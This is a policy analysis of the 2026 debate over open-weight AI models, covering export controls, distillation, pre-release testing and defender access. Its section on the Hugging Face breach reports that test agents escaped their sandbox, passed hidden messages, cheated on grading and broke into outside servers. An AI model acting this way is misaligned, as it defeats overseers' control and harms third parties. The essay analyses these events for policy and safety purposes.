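Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. He bases this on the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so in his view its labs can't build stronger models than American ones without American chips. He expects chip controls to also slightly reduce the danger of misuse, since fewer powerful models would come from places outside US jurisdiction.

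Anthropic makes this case most fully in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. The company cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close anyway, partly by getting around export controls. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The export rules didn't prevent this because they covered selling chips but not using them over the internet. Anthropic thinks America's lead could grow from several months to between one and two years if Washington closed these gaps and stopped distillation.

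The main objection is that the controls could push China into building an advanced chip industry of its own, which later controls couldn't restrict. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began and still can't make enough good ones. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the answer depends on timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If it is right, a delay of a year or two is very valuable, even if it means a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. Ding has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, and found that electricity took decades to change armies. If AI needs even ten years to shift the balance of power, the controls would give the United States a lead that hardly mattered and a more independent rival.

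Kimi K3 came out after both of them had written, and it doesn't settle the matter. A skeptic can say that the controls evidently failed to hold Moonshot back, while Anthropic can say that Moonshot must have used smuggled chips or distillation, though that explanation could cover almost any Chinese success.

The London law firm Mishcon de Reya criticizes much else in the statement but supports Amodei on this point. The firm's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that governments can realistically control only the chips, because chips are scarce and physically traceable, while anyone can copy software for almost nothing.

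### Action against distillation

Amodei's case against distillation follows from his case for chip controls. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets a lab build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. He thinks China can get within a few months of the United States this way, but not overtake it. Many of the labs he accuses publish their weights, but he considers this far less relevant than their backing from an authoritarian state.

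The distillation campaigns seem to have grown since Anthropic's February complaint about three Chinese labs. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign nearly twice as large as the three labs' combined, with 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). In a footnote that PPC Land summarizes, Amodei concedes that Anthropic often can't identify the accounts until they have already extracted a lot. He concludes that no company can solve the problem alone. In May, Anthropic had suggested passing a law to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and helping American labs share information about them.

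Anthropic has since done better on its own than that footnote implied. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If the same cut applied to a campaign of 29 million exchanges, between 290,000 and 2.9 million would remain. Even 290,000 might help a lab that chose its questions well, and Anthropic can't easily measure harvesting it doesn't detect. Still, a reduction that large makes government action seem less urgent than it did in July.

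Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), asks why distillation is on Amodei's list at all. He argues that if mandatory tests catch dangerous capabilities regardless of where a model got them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. Anthropic did give a safety reason in its February complaint, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), warning that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But a good test would also detect missing safeguards, so Masnick is mostly right about misuse.

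But he overlooks Amodei's larger fear, that a Chinese lab will build a model for the army. No American test would cover that model, and the main purpose of acting against distillation is to make it harder to build. Readers who share this fear have a good reason to support such action, but others will see mainly the commercial benefit to Anthropic.

Critics also say Anthropic is poorly placed to object to distillation because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Mishcon de Reya thinks a company that took other people's work without permission should explain better why nobody may take its outputs. The comparison is embarrassing, but it doesn't help policymakers judge whether distillation harms the United States. A more practical worry, which advocates raised with Axios before the letter came out, is that officials who treat distillation as theft could end up restricting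 open models whose developers never copied anyone.

### Mandatory testing

Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous, without anyone deciding this in advance. He also accepts that developers may find ways to make open models safer, and mentions research on "modular training strategies" by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio.

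Anthropic had published the details in June as a proposed framework for legislation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers hire an independent evaluator to review their tests, and that the government have the power to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would cover a model only if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform) and its developer either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

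K3 would probably meet the first condition. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the 10²⁵-operation line at 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹), or about 16 trillion tokens, which is an ordinary amount for a recent large model. But a startup that built a similar model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a stronger one, could stay under both financial limits and skip the tests. This gap is odd given how worried Anthropic is about distillation. In the July statement, Amodei describes the exemption as one for less capable models, and a rule written that way would close the gap.

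Masnick objects that a legal testing requirement can turn into expensive box-checking that only the biggest companies can afford. Mishcon de Reya agrees that a rich lab can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. It thinks a capability threshold with exemptions is the right structure, but doesn't want AI labs to set the threshold by themselves.

Even with a fair threshold, the same test could be much harder for open models to pass. The developer of a closed model can show an evaluator that its safeguards block dangerous requests, and can strengthen them if they don't. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, as Anthropic pointed out in May, so a careful evaluator would have to judge the model without them. An open model might therefore fail a test that a closed model with the same dangerous capabilities passes. Amodei could fairly say that this reflects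 a real difference in risk, but a rule that doesn't mention openness could still keep the strongest open models off the market while closed ones stayed on sale. He has never advocated banning open models as a category, but he does support a power that could stop the release of particular ones.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the framework, that regulators should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, much as they do with airplanes. Regulators can't recall downloaded weights the way they can ground a fleet, so the test before an open-weight release has to be right the first time.

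Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. This is a bigger problem than he makes it sound. If only the United States required tests and K3's successor failed them, Moonshot could still publish the weights from Beijing, and attackers anywhere could download them. The US government could forbid American businesses to use the model, but Amodei says that kind of ban does nothing about bad actors.

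He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since an engineered virus would threaten it too. According to Anthropic's May paper, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety. Anthropic expects them to help, because it thinks the United States can negotiate best from a large lead. But Anthropic is asking Beijing to accept American-style testing, and it doesn't explain why Beijing would agree while Anthropic is trying to keep Chinese labs from getting chips.

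### The statement beside the letter

Amodei went through the letter's claims near the end of his statement. The table sets his answers beside the text that Nvidia published.

| Subject | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | More organizations can build on advanced models | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights strengthen it across the industry | Agrees "at least for some use cases" |
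| Customer control | Customers keep their data and avoid lock-in | Agrees |
| Unlawful distillation | Use targeted legal and commercial measures | Agrees |
| Safeguards | Openness lets many researchers find flaws and develop protections | Doubts that openness necessarily makes this easier |
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more |
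| Timing of rules | Tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" | Test before release |

The signatories and Anthropic agree less about distillation than the table suggests. The signatories never say which kinds of distillation are unlawful, while Anthropic wants lawmakers to spell out that covert, large-scale distillation is illegal. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest legal claim at present, but a lab's terms of service don't bind someone who never agreed to them. A new law could fill that gap, and the two sides might well disagree about whether it was "targeted".

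On safety, by contrast, Amodei and the signatories disagree less than it seems. Amodei objects to the claim that openness "necessarily" makes safeguards easier to develop and "necessarily" favors defenders, but the signatories didn't use that word. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need comparable models, which could be true even if attackers gained more from them. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to make things worse.

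His example is biology, where he fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it, he says, would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid vaccines. The signatories wrote about hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes fix it within days. Both sides could be right about the field they chose, since each chose one that suits its argument.

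The clearest conflict between the letter and Anthropic's position is over timing, which would have made signing awkward. But OpenAI signed, even though it also wanted the government to evaluate new models quickly. Temperament may explain some of the difference, since Axios describes Anthropic as more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even where they don't disagree much. Anthropic also had less goodwill in Washington to lose after its dispute with the Pentagon over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

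### The charge of self-interest

After OpenAI and Google signed, David Sacks and Bill Gurley directed their accusation of self-interest at Anthropic alone. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model startup 01.AI, found the companies that hadn't signed far more interesting than those that had. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* collects their remarks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in not signing. It has released no open-weight models, investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. And if the White House was right about Moonshot, K3's developers had copied Anthropic's model.

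Amodei answers that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal", and that he has held the same views for many years. Anthropic's May paper and June framework both predate K3. But Anthropic was selling closed models all that time, so his consistency doesn't show whether conviction or business interests motivated him.

His opposition to a ban on Chinese models counts for more, because that measure would have helped his company most directly, by removing a much cheaper competitor. But nearly the whole industry had come out against such a ban by 27 July, so he lost little by joining them.

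Anthropic's support for testing is better evidence, because the rules would also apply to Claude. In Massachusetts it had endorsed a bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI backed a milder version without those provisions. A company that cared only about hurting its rivals would probably not support a bill that exposed it to lawsuits, though Anthropic, worth nearly a trillion dollars, can afford them better than most companies.

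The Next Web made a different charge, that Anthropic had used the letter's own argument in June. The company objected to the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried officials. About 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in a separate letter, which said the order took the best models away from defenders. Supporters of open weights make a similar argument against a ban on Chinese models. But Anthropic was asking to sell access to models it could still monitor or withdraw, and in his July statement Amodei treats the loss of that control as the main extra risk of open weights. The two positions are consistent, though both also suit the company.

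Mishcon de Reya accepts the security argument in principle but objects to the part about China. The firm notes that Anthropic sells its models to the US government and for defense work, and infers that Anthropic objects to powerful AI only when the wrong state has it. The firm says that may be the right policy for America, but it isn't a safety argument. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who also wants limits on his own government. In the June essay, he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and closing the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' personal data in bulk. He also wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. His remedy was regulation and independent oversight of the labs, whereas the letter's signatories would rather make good models available to many more people.

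The firm also doubts that keeping weights closed solves anything in the long run. Capabilities spread, thieves steal models and open alternatives improve, so closed weights at best provide more time. The firm would rather build systems that stay secure when attackers have the same tools. Anthropic's June framework includes some of that work, such as hardening the software that the internet runs on, screening orders for synthetic genes and stockpiling protective equipment. All of it takes time, which Amodei also hopes to gain from chip controls and testing.

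## Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

The signatories of the open-weights letter and Anthropic disagree most clearly about safety. The argument mixes three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that outsiders make a model safer when they can inspect it, that defenders gain more than attackers when anyone can have a capable model, and that relying on a few closed models is dangerous in itself. A breach at Hugging Face, which became public eight days before the letter, bears on all three.

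### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, the day Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out long series of actions by itself) had broken into its servers. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models its users download, and didn't know who was behind the agent.

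OpenAI (2026) reported five days later that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the filters it uses for customers in order to measure the most they could do.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access. Similar agents had got around both restrictions during training in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left each other messages and reached the internet through an internal service for installing software. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who responded when the service broke down in July didn't realize what it meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

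The agents mostly discussed the 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and over the next few days the group broke into the company's servers and copied some private data. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that about 700 agents took part. Most had already obtained their answers by an easier form of cheating, but kept going because they expected the grader to check their method as well. It didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores.

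Hugging Face staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions with closed frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on the company's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no credentials from the log left the company's systems. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions one unnamed American model that blocked the work, but Hugging Face referred to "models" and "providers" in the plural. If several companies' models blocked the requests, switching suppliers would not have solved the problem.

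### What each side concluded

Nvidia sided with the defenders who had been locked out. It argued that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run AI on their own infrastructure are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most", Axios reported on 27 July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. But Hugging Face also wrote, in a caveat its admirers tended to omit, that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

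OpenAI responded by approving more defenders. It added Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted organizations access to its models for security work. Brockman's *The Defender's Window* advises other organizations to apply before they need access. SANS, which trains security professionals, doesn't consider an exception process a fallback and prefers to have an open-weight model tested and ready. With advance approval, Hugging Face would also have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send the attacker's data to another company.

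Axios called the breach a live test of Dario Amodei's argument that nobody can revoke open weights, but the models that escaped were closed, which makes it an odd test. OpenAI's response supports his argument better, because the company deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and restricted its researchers' access to it. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell more than a hundredfold in the normal ChatGPT setup. This suggests that safeguards around a closed model can sharply reduce such behavior when the developer turns them on.

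The incident proves that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender responding to a breach, and that a weaker open model can be good enough for the job. It doesn't show how often either happens. It also reveals little about what criminals do with open weights, because the attacker was a frontier lab's closed models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, so they may be used in similar attacks.

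### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag by finding the earlier closed model that does about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

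AISI regards the months-long gap as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can download models with similar abilities but without the safeguards. Attackers will also find these models cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights. The main simulation was a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that involved writing attacks on the software behind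 the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average.

But K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten runs, so the institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own once given initial access. The best closed models completed it in six or seven runs out of ten. The simulated company network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a real network that someone is monitoring. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2, though K3 solved nothing in its hardest set.

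Open models can trail closed ones by only months and still be much less capable. Closed models made some of their biggest gains in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match those gains on the same schedule.

The head start also goes only to defenders the closed labs approve. Everyone else gets the new abilities when the attackers do, so an earlier open release can help them. Whether defenders gain overall therefore depends partly on how many the labs have approved. OpenAI didn't add even Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, to the program until after the breach.

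### Whether safeguards can survive release

The safeguards on GLM-5.2 could be removed, like those on any open model, and CAISI found that even when intact they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. A developer can still assess what the most dangerous users could do with a model, or try to keep it from learning the most dangerous material.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general abilities, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still fell below OpenAI's closed o3 model overall. In biology it was about level with the best open models of the time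 or slightly ahead, so they judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

The test is much more informative than checking how often the released version refuses. But if each model is compared only with those already available, releases that each add a little to what attackers can download will all pass, and the additions will accumulate. The comparison with o3 avoids this, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below a fixed danger threshold. A new open model as strong as K3 would need to pass that kind of test too.

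Developers can filter training data to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about sensitive biology. One version of the filter dropped every document with too many suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. Another used a small model to review some of the suspicious documents and select which to keep. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about sensitive biology and no worse on other tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training.

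*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the ten thousand steps needed to undo that filter would cost less than $100 in computing. The paper also tests filtering on protein models, which biologists use for research and developers usually publish openly. Leaving out virus data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, but even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, about $80 of computing restored what it had lost. The cost rose with model size, but a hundredfold increase would still leave it under $10,000. An attacker would also need suitable data and the skill to use it, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

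O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful against knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

Researchers have since found ways to make removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. They filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge to normal then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The result is encouraging, but filtering alone can be undone with so little text that 20 times as much is still a small amount.

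#### The modular approach that Amodei mentioned

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the AE Studio and Anthropic research that Amodei cited, describes a way to confine what a model learns about each sensitive subject to its own part of the network. The method adds a small group of neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the changes go mostly or entirely into the virology neurons, while the rest of the network stays frozen for much of the time. The developer can later delete those neurons, which removes most of what the model learned about virology.

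The researchers tested this on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. A single training run with four modules produces 16 possible versions of a model, because the developer can keep or delete each module. A lab could publish the version without any of the modules and offer the full version to vetted users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they did real tasks.

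One of the four modules in the experiment was for cybersecurity. An open model without that knowledge would be less useful to attackers, but also to a company trying to work out how somebody broke into its servers. If Z.ai had removed cybersecurity knowledge from GLM-5.2, Hugging Face might have been stuck.

### Why biology may differ from software

Withholding knowledge hinders defenders much less in biology than in computer security. Nearly every organization needs to defend its computers, while few people need detailed knowledge of how to make a biological virus more dangerous. An AI lab can realistically vet a few thousand virologists, but it would struggle to vet every hospital, school and small business.

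Some defenses also spread much faster than others. A programmer can fix a software flaw once and copy the fix to millions of machines for almost nothing. Brockman asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. A company can also run this kind of check before it publishes its software, so it can look for flaws before attackers can.

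A vaccine takes far longer, because it has to go through trials, factories and clinics before it protects anyone. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Even after its extra training, gpt-oss did much worse than human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. But models are improving, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting lab work.

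A rough calculation shows why the speed of the defense matters so much. Suppose defenders get a new ability *g* months before attackers and need *p* months to fix the weakness it exposes. They are then vulnerable for *p* − *g* months, or not at all if *p* is smaller. With a six-month head start, a browser company that needs one month is safe. A country that needs two years to vaccinate its population is exposed for 18 months. (AISI measured the head start only for hacking, so six months is an assumption for biology.)

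Some software takes much longer to fix than a browser, though. A hospital that has to replace old equipment may also need two years, leaving it exposed for as long as the country waiting for vaccines. So the important difference is how quickly people can fix a weakness, and biology has far more weaknesses that are slow to fix. The letter's signatories have a good case on well-maintained software. Amodei has the better case on engineered viruses, and his worry also applies to much of the world's old computer equipment.

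### Whether outside inspection makes models safer

The best-supported part of the letter's safety argument is that open weights help researchers. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights, and AISI has a team that depends on such access. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says open models bring more transparency and wider testing by outsiders, but also pose unique risks.

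But a flaw must also be fixed once it is found. The developer of a closed model can correct it for every customer at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a fix for an open model reaches only those who choose to install it. The paper was written for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, which makes its name by publishing weights and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

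Outsiders can inspect closed models too, if the developer lets them. METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents, and AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with some safeguards off. But the company decides who looks and when. An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, and the public heard about them only after the breach. Open weights wouldn't have helped in that case, because the agents came mostly from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

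### Whether a few closed models are a danger in themselves

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the refusals Hugging Face met in July, made it look risky to depend on closed models. According to Virginia Business, security leaders who protested the order argued that rival models, including one from Moonshot, had similar abilities. If they were right, the order limited defenders more than attackers.

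The labs that build the strongest models also cause accidents. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organizations during a test, and that Meta described similar behavior by its own models. Spreading powerful models more widely wouldn't obviously reduce this danger, because more organizations would then run tests that could go wrong.

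Open models can also create concentration of their own. If thousands of companies build on the same few sets of weights, their systems share the same flaws, and Tse and colleagues warn that many could fail together. Many people also get their open models from one place, Hugging Face. During the July breach, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters. Hugging Face checked its public models and found them clean, but an attacker who wanted to tamper with a popular model would have good reason to target the company again. Customers who use open weights don't depend on the developer, but they still depend on whoever distributes the files and, for a model as large as K3, usually on a hosting company too.

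### The August letter on cyber defense

On 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its full report on the breach, more than 100 companies called for a worldwide effort to strengthen computer security. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026), as well as Google (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Anthropic had not signed the July letter, but here it joined several of that letter's most important signatories.

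OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* shows that the two sides agree on a lot. Its signatories expect AI attacks to become far more common within months. They want governments to expand trusted access programs faster and to help hospitals, water utilities and local authorities get AI for defense. They advise organizations to use cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems, much as the July letter does. They even write that "no single company should control the future".

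The August letter calls for wider access without mentioning open weights, so Anthropic can take it to mean more vetted accounts on closed services, while Nvidia's allies can take it to mean more downloads. The July signatories had avoided disagreement in the same way by leaving out China. TechInformed points out that the August letter contains no deadlines or binding commitments, so signing it required little of the signatories. Still, none of them argued that keeping models closed would protect hospitals for long. They all assumed that attackers would soon have strong AI and that defenders would need it first.

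### Measurements that would settle the claims

Amodei wants testing before release to answer these questions. Such tests can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but not how many defenders will use it or how quickly they will fix the flaws it finds. For software, researchers would also need to track what happens after a major open release, such as how long attackers take to exploit newly found flaws and how long different kinds of organizations take to fix them. The signatories are right if even small hospitals usually fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Their case is weaker if only large technology companies do, because those companies needed the least help.

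Hugging Face's experience would be easy to turn into an experiment. Several security teams could analyze the same attack log, some with an open model on their own machines and others with approved access to a closed one. The results should include the time needed to get approved.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities for biology studies of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, and limits on acceptable risk. Researchers could give one group of beginners a model and another only ordinary internet access, then compare how well they do on harmless laboratory tasks. Tests of whether removed knowledge stays removed should report how much money and expertise it takes to restore the knowledge, because 10,000 training steps can sound like a strong safeguard even if they cost only $100. These tests should also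 cover models with far more than 7 billion parameters. The Consensus also calls for worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used.

To test the claim about inspection, someone would have to count the serious flaws that outsiders find in open models and in closed ones, then check how many copies in use have the fix six months later. Nobody can check private copies, but the large hosting companies could report on theirs. To measure the danger of concentration, someone would have to count how often refusals, outages or government orders cut defenders off from closed models, and how many essential services run on the same open model.

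## What the coalition and Washington did after the letter

Officials acted without waiting for measurements like these. Between August and November 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese labs of copying American models, and the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips abroad. Americans could still download Chinese weights, as the signatories wanted. But officials had begun most of this work before July, and none seems to have cited the letter as a reason for any action they took or decided against.

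The signatories never formed their own organization. Microsoft closed the list after ten days, and the 273 signatories don't seem to have submitted a filing, testified to Congress or run a lobbying campaign as a group. The closest thing to a successor is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on Monday 27 July, the first working day after the letter.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The alliance's members build and share open software for defending computers and controlling AI agents. Much of their work concerns the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools and limits what it may do with them. Nvidia's launch announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, argues that security depends on an agent's permissions, guardrails and logs as well as on whether its weights are open. The argument is sensible, but it also serves the commercial interests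 of the many members that sell these controls.

The membership also grew quickly. On launch day, Axios listed SpaceX's AI business, Thinking Machines and more than 25 others, while StorageReview reported more than 35 members in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. By 4 August there were more than 120, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. As with the letter, later copies of Nvidia's launch post don't show the order in which members joined. By late October the post named 122 "inaugural partners", including Amazon, which had joined eight days after the launch.

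Sixty of those 122 also signed the letter. They make up about half of the alliance but only 22% of the letter's signatories. Five of the eight large model developers that signed the letter joined the alliance (Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and SpaceX), while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. None of the investors who signed the letter joined, which makes sense for a group whose members are supposed to contribute software. The members that did not sign the letter include many security companies, such as Okta and Fortinet, and some large software buyers, such as Visa and Capital One.

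They contributed a wide range of software. Nvidia released NOOA, a framework for testing and tracing what an agent does. Mistral published the weights of Shieldstral, a model that checks text and images for unsafe content. Uber opened parts of the system it uses to reconstruct what its AI agents did in more than 200,000 sessions a day. Some contributions were older than the alliance, including SpaceX's Grok Build, a programming tool whose code it had published in mid-July.

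Nvidia's post also says SpaceX plans to release the weights of "the Grok line of models". This is a bigger promise than anything in the letter, but it has no date, and Elon Musk had already missed his own deadline for releasing Grok 3.

#### A system for reporting accidents

The alliance's main joint project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, a proposed system for reporting accidents and near misses with AI agents. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on a draft. Companies would report incidents confidentially, and the working group would look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. Members would also have deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

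A system like this could have helped Hugging Face in July, when the company didn't yet know that the agents in its servers were OpenAI's. But OpenAI isn't a member of the alliance, and neither are Anthropic and Meta, which have reported similar accidents with their own models. Because SAFE is voluntary, it can't collect reports from labs that don't join, so it would currently miss some of the most useful ones.

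OpenAI and Anthropic do not object to industry security groups in general. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported that both were founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI that year. Anthropic may have stayed out of the new alliance because of its policy message, but that doesn't explain OpenAI's absence, since OpenAI had just signed a letter with much the same message. Unlike signing the letter, joining the alliance would have required contributing open tools and working under Nvidia's leadership.

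Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, The Stack reported. The foundation had been a partner from the start and, according to Virtualization Review (2026), described its role as giving competitors a neutral place to collaborate. It was also one of the letter's 25 launch signatories, so its neutrality between companies doesn't extend to open weights. After the handover, SAFE was still the only proposal open for comment on the alliance's site.

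#### What the alliance wants from government

In its launch post, Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against "blanket restrictions" on the most capable ones. The letter's signatories had opposed "premature" restrictions. The new wording is easier to satisfy, since a rule that applied only to the few models that failed a safety test would not be a blanket restriction. The post also lists "rigorous evaluation" as something that should accompany openness, but doesn't specify who should evaluate the models or what should happen to those that do badly.

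Red Hat cites the defense of Hugging Face as its reason for signing the letter, and describes its work on SAFE as continuing that effort. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* also invites new members to "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators". Unlike the letter, the alliance has the staff support and membership rules that a lobbying coalition needs, but its public output so far is mostly software.

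### Action against distillation

The White House had taken up distillation three months before the letter. In a memorandum issued on 23 April, its science office said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were deliberately copying on an industrial scale. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the memorandum in June as a first step. Michael Kratsios, who made the accusation against Moonshot in July, runs the science office.

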